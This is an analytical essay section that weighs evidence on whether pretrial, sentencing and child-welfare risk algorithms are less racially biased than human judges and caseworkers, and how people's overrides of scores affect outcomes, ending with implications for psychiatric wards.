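Singh and Castillo recommend the rule of taking the models' lowest score only for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the person being judged. On a psychiatric ward, the rule would suit a score that can lead to seclusion. If the score triggers a suicide alert that leads to a phone call, using the lowest one would deny help to patients about whom the models disagree.

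## Whether an algorithm is less biased than the people it would replace

A court deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to know how it compares with the alternative, which is usually a judge making the same prediction without it. The case for the algorithm has four premises:

1. Human evaluators are biased and inconsistent.
2. On the same cases, an algorithm makes fewer errors than they do, or its errors fall more equally on different groups.
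3. The comparison uses the outcome that matters for the decision.
4. People can inspect and improve an algorithm more easily than they can a person.

If all four are true, a court that wants less bias should prefer the algorithm. Most of the direct evidence comes from bail hearings in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

### How biased were New York's bail judges?

A bail hearing in New York usually lasted a few minutes, over a video link. The judge saw the charge, the criminal record and a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so the judges already had some help from a tool. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The judges released 77% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants.

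That gap could reflect a difference in risk. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimated how much of the gap remains between defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. The study used 595,186 cases and defined misconduct as a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved, but New York assigned judges by rota, so lenient and strict judges at the same court saw similar people. Suppose the misconduct rate among released defendants is 26% for judges who release 70% of defendants, 30% for judges who release 80%, and 34% for judges who release 90%. Extending this trend gives 38% for a judge who releases everybody, so 38 of every 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released. A judge who releases 80 of those 100 releases 24 who commit misconduct (63% of the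 38) and 56 who don't (90% of the other 62). Researchers can calculate both percentages separately for white and Black defendants and compare them.

After adjusting for the time and place of the hearing, the researchers found a gap of 6.8 percentage points between the release rates of white and Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 4.2 points. By this measure, 87% of the judges treated Black defendants more harshly. The gap was larger among stricter judges, experienced judges and judges who saw fewer Black defendants.

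Arnold and colleagues attribute the gap partly to prejudice or false stereotypes and partly to statistical discrimination, in which a judge treats individuals as riskier because their group's average risk is higher. Their method depends on extending a line beyond the most lenient judges, but the main finding held when they extended it in other ways.

The judges were also inconsistent. The average release rate was about 73%, but some judges released 85% or more of their defendants, so for some people, going to jail depended on which judge was on duty. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, note that people find it hard to reason about probabilities, which makes such predictions difficult even for experienced judges. The first premise is therefore well supported for bail.

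### The New York bail simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated what would have happened if a model had made these decisions. They trained a model that combines many small decision trees, using about 555,000 cases from the same period. It predicted missed court dates from the defendant's age, charge and criminal record, without using race. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

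To compare the model with judges, the researchers had to deal with selective labels. Their first method again used the differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 80, and 14 miss court. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and let the model detain the 10 it rates riskiest. If 7 of those 10 missed court, only 11 of the remaining 80 did, so the model does better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. The researchers don't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90 defendants.

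This method can only test a model that detains more people than a lenient judge does. To simulate a model that also releases people whom judges detained, the researchers had to assume how those people would have behaved. They first assumed that detained defendants would have missed court as often as released defendants with similar records, then tested how much the results depended on this assumption.

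In the main simulation, the model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or detain up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. The table shows how the racial mix of the people detained changed when the total number stayed the same.

| Who decides | Fall in missed court dates | Black share of those detained | Hispanic share of those detained |
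|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57% | 32% |
| Model | 24.7% | 60% | 30% |
| Model, with equal detention rates for every group | 23.0% | 49% | 33% |

The study is often cited as showing that an algorithm can reduce crime and racial disparity together, but disparity fell only because people added a constraint to the model. Without it, the model would have detained slightly more Black defendants than the judges did. The constraint barely weakened the reduction in crime, but a county that imposed it would need to set cut-offs by race, which American courts might not allow.

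Later estimates cast some doubt on the assumption about detained defendants. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), which uses nearly the same cases, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trained an ordinary regression on released defendants. It predicted that 31% of white defendants and 34% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. The estimates based on lenient judges were higher, at about 35% and 44%. Judges therefore seem to have detained people who were riskier than their records suggested, perhaps because of something the judges learned at the hearing. If so, releasing those people would lead to more missed court dates than a model trained on the records predicts.

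### A larger racial gap than the judges'

The judges' 4.2-point gap allows a more direct test of the second premise. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied the same measure to the type of model Kleinberg and colleagues used, with the cut-off set to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did. They also tested a regression inspired by the PSA, the points table that produced Daniel's score in the first section. None of the models used race as an input.

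| Who decides | Gap in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct |
|---|---|
| Judges | 4.2 points |
| Decision-tree model | 7.9 points |
| Regression inspired by the PSA | 6.7 points |
| Regression in the 2024 paper | About 5 points |

On this evidence, replacing New York's judges with an ordinary model would have left the racial gap about the same or made it wider. The papers do not compare the judges with the models in this way, but they use the same or nearly the same cases and measure. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* also challenges the idea that AI improves on human decisions, but it compares a model with data rather than with judges.

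A model that does not use race can still produce such a gap through its other inputs. The 2024 paper examined 12 common inputs, including past convictions, missed court dates and the type of charge, and found that all of them differed between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction, which raised their scores. Judges also use these records, but they may give them less weight or consider other factors.

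### Less biased by which measure?

The 7.9-point gap is an average of two gaps, one among people who would commit misconduct if released and one among people who would not. The published estimates for the decision-tree model imply roughly these figures:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, among people who would not commit misconduct | 85% | 83% |
| Released, among people who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
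| Would commit misconduct, among people detained | 55% | 70% |

Among defendants who would not have missed court or been arrested, Black defendants were therefore only slightly more likely than white defendants to be detained under the model. Most of the 7.9 points comes from defendants who would have missed court or been arrested, among whom white defendants were more likely to be released. That is still unequal treatment, but it is less worrying than the headline figure suggests if the main concern is needless detention.

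In the last row of the table, which is the least certain, the model's decisions to detain were correct more often for Black defendants than for white ones. As in the dispute over COMPAS, one measure suggests that the model is biased against Black defendants and another suggests the opposite.

Judges could also have a smaller gap because they are worse at predicting. A judge who detained 27% of defendants by lottery would have no racial gap, since the lottery would ignore everything about them. This would excuse the model's larger gap only if the judges were less accurate, and the evidence on that conflicts. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation suggests that they were. But the estimates behind the table imply that about 30% of the people released by the model would commit misconduct, give or take 3 points, compared with about 30% of those the judges released. These figures include new arrests,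 while Kleinberg and colleagues looked mainly at missed court dates, so both results could be right.

A different measure is more favourable to algorithms. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) compares people who were equally risky on the evidence available at the time, rather than people who would later behave the same way. The paper tests this method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, and found a weapon in 1.7% of frisks.

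The gap shrank to 3 or 4 points when the researchers adjusted for everything the officers had recorded, as most studies do, but rose to about 15 points when they adjusted only for the estimated chance that the person had a weapon. The usual method hid most of the gap because it treated reasons such as "furtive movements" as legitimate, although they were poor predictors of a weapon and officers recorded them more often for some groups. A large gap remained even when the researchers allowed for errors of half the base rate in their risk estimates.

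By this measure, an algorithm with a single cut-off has an advantage over people. It treats everyone with the same score alike, so it can fail only if its scores are wrong or leave out useful information. The same model could therefore be less fair than the judges by Arnold and colleagues' measure and fairer by Jung and colleagues' measure. Jung and colleagues did not test an algorithm against the officers, and no direct comparison of judges and a model seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

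### What judges care about besides the prediction

A judge may reasonably release a high-risk defendant because she knows that, if detained, he would lose his job or his children would be put into care. If the model predicts only missed court dates, a simulation will count her decision as an error.

Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In their simulation, using a model trained on missed court dates reduced every category of crime, including violent crime. Violent crime should have risen if judges had been accepting more missed court dates to prevent it. A wish to limit racial disparity could not explain the judges' results either, because the model with equal detention rates still did much better than the judges did.

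Ashesh Rambachan devised a test that distinguishes a judge's mistakes about risk from her view of which harms matter more. Suppose a judge releases people with one kind of record, half of whom miss court, and detains people with another kind, at most 40% of whom would have missed court if released. No view about the relative harm of missed court dates and needless detention can justify both decisions. Unless the judge has some other reason to favour the first group, she must have misjudged the risks. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York judges systematically make such mistakes.

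That is strong evidence that some judges predict badly, but a weak case for replacing all of them. The 20% is a minimum, and the test cannot show whether the other judges predict well. The evidence does suggest a more limited use of algorithms, in the kinds of cases where judges have been shown to predict badly.

None of these tests accounts for a defendant's job or children, or for the harm that jail does to the defendant. New York law at the time allowed judges to detain people only because they might miss court, so the simulation is a fair test of how well judges did their legal task. It does not test whether the law set them the right task. A missed court date is a better outcome label than an arrest in one respect, because it does not depend on where police patrol, but it does not distinguish someone who forgot the date from someone who fled.

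The simulations also assume that the model's decision is final. In practice, judges can depart from a recommendation, which reduces the gains if they reject good advice and increases them if they correct bad advice.

### Are algorithms easier to inspect and repair?

The best argument for algorithms may be that people can fix them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) makes this argument but rejects the idea that an algorithm is objective simply because it uses data. If developers keep records of the choices they made in building an algorithm, a court can examine those choices and test the effect of changing them. A judge's reasons are harder to check, since she may not know how a defendant's race affected her decision.

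The 2024 paper by Arnold and colleagues describes one way to repair a biased algorithm. If Black defendants have on average 0.3 more felony convictions than white defendants who would behave the same way if released, the developers subtract 0.3 from each Black defendant's count. They make the corresponding adjustment to every other input, then fit the formula to the adjusted data. In the original regression, Black defendants scored 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The repair removed that difference and reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance between prediction and outcome) by 12.1%.

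The result, which the researchers call a "free lunch", combines two changes. Correcting for selective labels on its own reduced the error by about 12.5%, and removing the racial gap then increased it slightly. A county that corrected only for selective labels would get a slightly more accurate tool with about as much bias as before.

The repair also requires the tool to use each defendant's race when it calculates the score. Arnold and colleagues say the repair's legal standing is unclear. A court could face a disparate impact claim if it leaves the gap in place and a disparate treatment claim if it corrects the gap.

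An algorithm may go uninspected even if people could inspect it in principle. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and outsiders do not know what kind of formula combines them. Publishing the formula is not enough either, since OxRec's was public for years before anyone checked the Dutch code against it. The fourth premise is true only of tools whose owners allow checks and that somebody does check.

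Judges can be scrutinised too, since Arnold and colleagues estimated a racial gap for each of the 268 judges. They also simulated a remedy in which officials gave the most discriminatory judges separate release quotas for white and Black defendants. This reduced the average gap by 36%, and quotas for all judges almost eliminated it. Judges would probably resist such quotas, which raise the same legal problem as separate cut-offs in a tool. But the simulation shows that measuring bias can help to correct it, whether a person or a program makes the decisions.

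### One tool or many judges

When a county replaces its judges with one tool, it replaces many different sets of mistakes with a single set. A defendant whom one judge treats unfairly may get a fairer judge at the next hearing, but a flawed formula will make the same mistake every time.

This objection is weaker if the judges mostly share the same bias. In New York, 87% of them treated Black defendants more harshly, so being sent to another judge would often not have helped. With a single tool, one correction also fixes every later case. The danger is greatest when an institution is slow to look for mistakes or depends on the tool too heavily to switch it off.

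The average judge may also not be the right standard. New York's judges had a few minutes for each case, and a county might get better decisions by giving its judges more time, more information or regular feedback. Nobody has compared a model with judges working under such conditions. Defenders of algorithms can fairly reply that a court has to choose among the options it has, and that most courts cannot send every defendant to an unhurried judge.

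Even so, a tool is not acceptable just because it outperforms the average judge. Canada's prison service could not have met the duty at issue in *Ewert v. Canada* by showing that its staff would have guessed worse than its tools. A comparison with people can justify choosing one imperfect method over another, but the institution must still correct any error it knows about.

### Psychiatrists and psychologists

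The psychiatric evidence is much thinner. There is good evidence that forensic experts are biased, but hardly any that an algorithm would be less biased.

The best-known bias among experts is allegiance bias, a tendency to favour the side that hired them. Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested it by paying 108 forensic psychiatrists and psychologists to score the same offenders' files. They told some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

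The experts in this study were already using risk-assessment tools, the Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised and Static-99R. A tool cannot remove a bias that enters through the ratings people give it. The allegiance effect was smaller for Static-99R, which relies more on facts such as age and past convictions, than for the checklist, which requires the expert to judge traits such as lack of remorse. An algorithm that took its inputs directly from official records would reduce the effect further, but it would inherit any bias in those records.

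*A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025) describes several other biases among forensic mental health experts. Experts may be more likely to find a woman legally insane than a man, and may mistake an autistic person's distant manner for a lack of empathy. An expert who works on a ward where many patients fake psychosis may come to expect faking elsewhere. Experts tend to see bias in their colleagues but not in themselves, and they often get no feedback that could correct them.

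The article also warns against "technological protection", the belief that using an algorithm makes an expert objective. It proposes changing how people work instead. In one method, the expert examines the most relevant and least suggestive material first, and forms a view before reading, for example, that a lawyer suspects the defendant of faking. But fewer than a third of the 22 studies in a review it cites examined ways to reduce bias, so it is not clear how much such methods help.

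No psychiatric study resembles the New York comparisons, and the two Toronto studies of aggression are no substitute for one. An algorithm would have no information about which side was paying, unless the lawyer's letter was among the documents given to a language model. But a court needs more from an evaluator than freedom from allegiance bias.

Arnold and colleagues suggest that their method could work in medicine where patients are assigned to clinicians more or less at random. Some emergency departments may meet that condition, because the rota determines which psychiatrist decides whether a patient stays in hospital. Researchers could use the outcomes of patients whom lenient psychiatrists sent home to estimate what would have happened if patients admitted by stricter ones had also gone home, then compare the psychiatrists' decisions with a model's. This might work for aggression, but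 suicide is so rare that even a large hospital would probably have too few deaths for researchers to measure a difference between groups.

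## What happens when judges and clinicians use the score

The New York bail simulations assumed that the model's decision was final, but in practice a person nearly always decides. Virginia law (*Use of artificial intelligence-based tool*, Code of Virginia) requires the judicial officer or other responsible person to make every decision about detention, sentencing and parole. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on courts, points out that a tool may therefore predict better than judges without improving their decisions.

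### Equal scores, unequal detention

Suppose a tool scores 100 white and 100 Black defendants. In each group, it gives 70 people a low score and recommends release, and it gives 30 a high score and recommends detention. The judge can override either recommendation.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Detained despite a low score | 7 of 70 | 14 of 70 |
| Detained with a high score | 18 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
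| All detained | 25 | 38 |

If the judge had followed every recommendation, she would have detained 30 people in each group. Instead she detained 13 more Black defendants than white ones, because her overrides favoured white defendants at both high and low scores. An audit of the tool alone would show no difference between the groups.

Biased overrides do not prove that the tool has widened the racial gap in detentions. If the judge used to detain 20 white and 40 Black defendants, the gap has fallen from 20 people to 13, but if she used to detain 28 and 35, it has risen from 7 to 13.

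A decision that combines a tool's score with a judge's own assessment can be more biased than either one alone, or less biased than both. Suppose the tool wrongly flags ten Black defendants as risky, and the judge wrongly flags ten others. If she detains everyone whom either she or the tool flags, she detains all 20. If she detains only people whom both flag, she detains none of the 20.

Laboratory experiments suggest that advice from an algorithm has a modest effect on people. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another, the advice made predictions more accurate and reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. Field studies are more informative, because real judges have reputations to protect and aims other than accurate prediction.

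### Virginia's sentencing scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sexual offences. The state's sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail for nonviolent offenders with low scores and allowed longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores. Judges could depart from the guidelines in either case.

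*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders just above and just below the cut-off for low risk, who differed little except in the recommendation they received. Those who just qualified as low risk were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The low-risk recommendation influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people who received it avoided incarceration.

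The researchers estimated the overall effect by comparing changes in sentencing for offenders who were eligible for a score with changes for those who were not. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, so total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same. This shift should have reduced crime if the scores helped judges identify the riskiest people, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

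Part of the explanation is that judges were reluctant to incarcerate young people, who tend to have high scores. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. A judge may spare a 19-year-old because she considers teenagers less blameworthy, not because she misjudged the risk. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have counted such decisions as prediction errors and so overstated what a tool could achieve.

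The scores may also have given judges little new information. Even a model the researchers built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although it could still sort many defendants by risk.

The published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen but young people's sentences would have been longer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that reoffending would have risen slightly. Because Virginia's judges did not follow the recommendations strictly, the state missed some of the reduction in incarceration it wanted, but young defendants received shorter sentences than they otherwise would have.

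Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that introducing the scores changed the racial gap in sentences across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. But the gap grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants there had higher scores, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

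### The Tulane study

A later study of Virginia seems at first to contradict these findings. It covered more than 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny (theft), according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024). The study appears to be *AI Enforcement*, a working paper by Yi-Jen Ho, Wael Jabar and Yifan Zhang listed in Tulane's *Research Notes* (2023).

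The tool's recommendations of alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Their jail terms fell by nearly a month on average. Judges tend to sentence women more leniently than men, and the recommendations also narrowed that gap.

Ho found that judges generally treated Black and white defendants with the same risk scores equally harshly, but overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants. Black offenders were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to receive an alternative punishment, and their jail terms were about a month longer.

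The two studies' results differ less than their headlines suggest. The reduction in jail time in the Tulane study applies to people for whom the tool recommended leniency. Stevenson and Doleac also found a reduction for this group, but longer sentences for people with high scores cancelled it out. A state that looked only at low-risk offenders would wrongly conclude that the tool had lowered its prison population.

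They also agree on how judges used the recommendations. Another abstract of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) reports that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants. But this does not prove that the tool widened the racial gap, because judges may have treated defendants just as unequally without it. Only Stevenson and Doleac's comparison over time tests this, and it found no clear change statewide.

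Ho's conclusion that following the tool reduces reoffending is the weakest part of the Tulane study. When the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, the reoffending rate was about 14% if the judge agreed and 25.71% if the judge chose incarceration instead. But a judge who rejects a recommendation of leniency may have seen something alarming in the file. The people she jailed could then have been riskier all along, in which case the higher rate would reflect good judgement rather than a mistake.

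Stevenson and Doleac's evidence supports that reading. They compared people on either side of the cut-off and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so it is unlikely to explain why the people judges incarcerated reoffended so much more often.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky's judges already had access to each defendant's predicted risk before June 2011. A new law then required them to consider it and recommended against money bail (a sum the defendant must post to get out of jail) for anyone at low or moderate risk.

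Megan Stevenson compared actual release rates with what they would have been if judges had followed every recommendation. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, from 63% to 100%. The rate rose by 4 points, to 67%. A simulation that assumed full compliance would have overstated the increase about ninefold.

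Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The formula for predicting risk stayed the same, so any change in decisions should come from the recommendation. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, decisions not to set money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. This is compatible with the small rise in releases, since some of those defendants would have posted bail and been released anyway.

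The estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the law also made judges look at predictions that some had previously ignored. In a 2025 version of the paper, Albright estimates that judges had already used the predictions in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other cases lowers the estimate to an increase of 30–40% among defendants near the cut-off. The recommendation also affected decisions about people facing misdemeanour charges with no risk factors, even though judges could have learned almost nothing new about them from the prediction.

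Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the legislature's recommendation can point to it. The same pattern would appear if judges were just deferring to the legislature. But in Virginia, overall incarceration of sex offenders fell after the state introduced scores that could only justify longer sentences for them. Stevenson and Doleac think low scores may have protected judges from blame for being lenient.

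Black defendants in Kentucky benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges read "moderate risk" as close to low risk for a white defendant but as a warning for a Black one. Albright's 2024 paper instead found that the main cause was that judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation for defendants of any race.

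A racial gap can arise even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, when the judges who see more Black defendants follow the recommendation less often. In a hypothetical example, one judge sees 80 white and 20 Black moderate-risk defendants and follows the recommendation against money bail for 80% of each group. Another sees 20 white and 80 Black defendants and follows it for 40% of each group. Together they spare 72 of the 100 white defendants from money bail, but only 48 of the 100 Black defendants.

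Training a judge to treat equal scores equally would not help in this example, because both judges already do. The state would instead have to find out why judges in some places reject the recommendation. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gives them less political protection in more racially mixed areas.

### A randomised trial of the PSA

Virginia and Kentucky introduced their tools everywhere at once, so researchers had to infer what would have happened without them. Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided this problem by running the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court. The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw scores from the PSA, Daniel's points table, in a randomly chosen subset and decided the rest without the scores.

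Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges given the PSA followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it, and this held across sexes and racial groups. The 70% is therefore a poor measure of influence, because a judge who followed the recommendation might have made the same decision without it. The same caution applies to the high agreement between Dutch probation officers and OxRec.

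The trial rules out a large effect on errors but not a moderate one. The main outcomes occurred in about 30% of cases. If half of the cases had a score, a difference of up to about 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. For a racial group that made up a quarter of the cases, a difference of up to about 8 points could be. The lack of a significant racial difference is therefore only weak evidence that the PSA affects racial groups equally when judges use it.

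A second analysis, by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, compared the judges' unaided decisions with the PSA's recommendations. The recommendations had a higher false positive rate and more errors overall, so following them would have led to needless cash bail more often. Requiring judges in that court to follow the PSA would probably have made decisions worse. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, the algorithm did better than judges, but it was more complex than the PSA and was compared with different judges.

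### Which overrides help?

A judge can improve on a tool only if she knows something relevant that the tool does not use. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used the random assignment of bail cases to compare judges' overrides with an algorithm's recommendations, and found that some judges did better than the algorithm.

To find out why, the researchers collected more details from case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's advice. Adding these details to a model made it better at predicting the decisions of the successful judges, but worse at predicting those of the others. The successful judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will miss court or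 be arrested.

The study covers only 62 judges, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, a court should allow overrides but examine them. It could record the reason for each one, check which reasons predict misconduct, and show judges their own results. It would also need to compare the results by race, since a reason such as an out-of-state address or homelessness may be more common in one racial group.

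Overrides can also counteract a tool's bias. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues describe staff whose judgement made decisions less unequal than the algorithm alone would have. Overrides in Virginia had the opposite effect, so a general rule to trust either people or scores would be wrong in one of the two places.

### Scores that people ignore

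Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in 2020. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and officials for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pruss explains that the most common reason was that they did not find it helpful. This was partly because activists, lawyers and academics had persuaded the sentencing commission to remove parts of it.

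The interviews are good evidence of what judges thought of the tool, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. People do not always notice what has influenced them, and a judge may prefer to say that she relies on her own judgement.

Defence lawyers can be just as reluctant to use predictive software. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests, the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. Yet they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

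The lawyers did not want to change their routines and doubted that the software would help. Some distrusted a prediction that left out facts they knew, even though it was more accurate than their own. Their distrust was partly reasonable, because a prediction based on past sentences can't account for something unusual about a client. But a lawyer could have started from the prediction and adjusted for the unusual fact.

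*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines how child-protection staff reason about a score. It analyses transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams a score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. These teams looked at the score only after reaching an initial decision.

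The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Staff accepted scores that agreed with their own view without question and dismissed scores in the middle of the scale as uninformative. When a score contradicted the team's view, they usually discounted it, saying that the tool gave too much weight to old records or lacked information about the family's current situation.

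Some of these explanations were sound. The tool did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect that a parent had just injured a child. But staff questioned the tool only when its score differed from their own judgement, which is a poor way to find their own mistakes. Many also did not know how it worked. Some wrongly thought it used parents' criminal records.

When people saw the score probably mattered. The Colorado teams had committed to a judgement before they saw it, whereas the Dutch software showed officers OxRec's category just before they gave their final judgement. Showing the score after people have formed a judgement protects their independence but makes them less likely to use the score to correct that judgement.

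A score's influence may also change as new staff replace experienced ones. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of a child-abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived. It did not find that this pattern differed by the child's race. In an office with high turnover, staff could come to rely on the tool more each year, the reverse of what happened in Virginia's courts.

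### When scores change decisions in child protection

Other child-protection offices have seen larger effects. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Decisions about lower-risk children hardly changed. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

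The Northampton supervisors saw the score together with the case file, which may be one reason it influenced them more than it did the Colorado teams. The tools and the decisions also differed, so nobody can attribute the difference in influence to timing alone.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found that after Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a screening tool, the gaps between Black and white children narrowed both in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting such tools reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by about 1%, mainly among low-risk, Hispanic and Black children.

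These results show that giving officials a risk score need not increase racial inequality. They apply only partly to courts, because a child-protection score can lead to help for a family as well as the removal of a child, while a high bail score seldom benefits the defendant.

### Weighing the studies that find no change

Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles, most of which found that tools left racial gaps unchanged or reduced them. UMass Chan Medical School's *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* (2024), a summary of that review, adds that in one of the three exceptions, white people received longer probation sentences than Black people after the tool was introduced.

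Only six of the 21 articles had strong methods. Five of those found no harmful effect, and one found a possible increase in disparity. These results still favour the tools, but they come from only a few studies. UMass Chan concludes that the evidence supports using them, particularly the short checklists for pretrial decisions, which researchers have studied most.

That recommendation goes a little too far, because a study can find no change either because judges used the tool fairly or because they didn't use it. UMass Chan itself suggests that some studies found no effect because judges never received the scores or did not rely on them. Such a study cannot show what would happen if the same court later told its judges to follow the tool. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to report how often people overrode the score in each group and how often they would have made the same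 decision without it.

A statewide average can also hide opposite effects. Virginia's racial gap showed no clear change statewide but grew in the courts that relied most on the scores. This should worry a court that plans to make its judges follow a tool more closely. However, Stevenson and Doleac picked out those courts after the fact, and their simulations of full compliance gave only weak evidence of a wider gap.

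The evidence that tools reduce incarceration has similar weaknesses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Jodi Viljoen and colleagues' review of 22 studies, in which tools lowered the odds of incarceration by 37%. If that effect is real, it would reduce an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the randomised trial found no comparable change in error rates.

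Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also conclude that judges show no sign of relying too much on tools. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) similarly reports that judges often treat recommendations as advice. This is a fair description of most American courts so far, but Albright's results are a reason not to generalise. Kentucky's judges changed many decisions when the law gave them a recommendation that protected them from blame. A recommendation to detain could offer the same protection, and a judge who wanted to avoid criticism would then have little reason to question a false positive.

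### What this means for psychiatric wards

The court studies provide little evidence about psychiatric practice. All 21 articles in the UMass Chan summary concern tools that turn a score directly into a risk level, rather than structured professional judgement, the method used in the HCR-20 checklist for violence risk.

In the Finnish and Toronto ward studies, staff usually responded to high DASA scores. But a patient with a high score is often visibly agitated, so nurses might have responded the same way without the score.

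Sonali Singal and colleagues found the closest parallel to the racial pattern in Virginia, a gap in restraint that remained after adjusting for DASA scores. Biased overrides would produce such a gap, but so would differences in symptom severity. The study also cannot show whether using the DASA made restraint more or less equal.

A hospital could find out by adapting the court trial. Nurses would complete the DASA for every patient, but the staff who decide on medication and seclusion would see the score only on randomly chosen wards or in randomly chosen weeks. The hospital could then compare how often staff medicate or seclude patients from different ethnic groups who have the same score, both when staff see the score and when they don't. The nurse who fills in the checklist would have to stay out of those decisions, which may be hard to arrange on a small ward at night.
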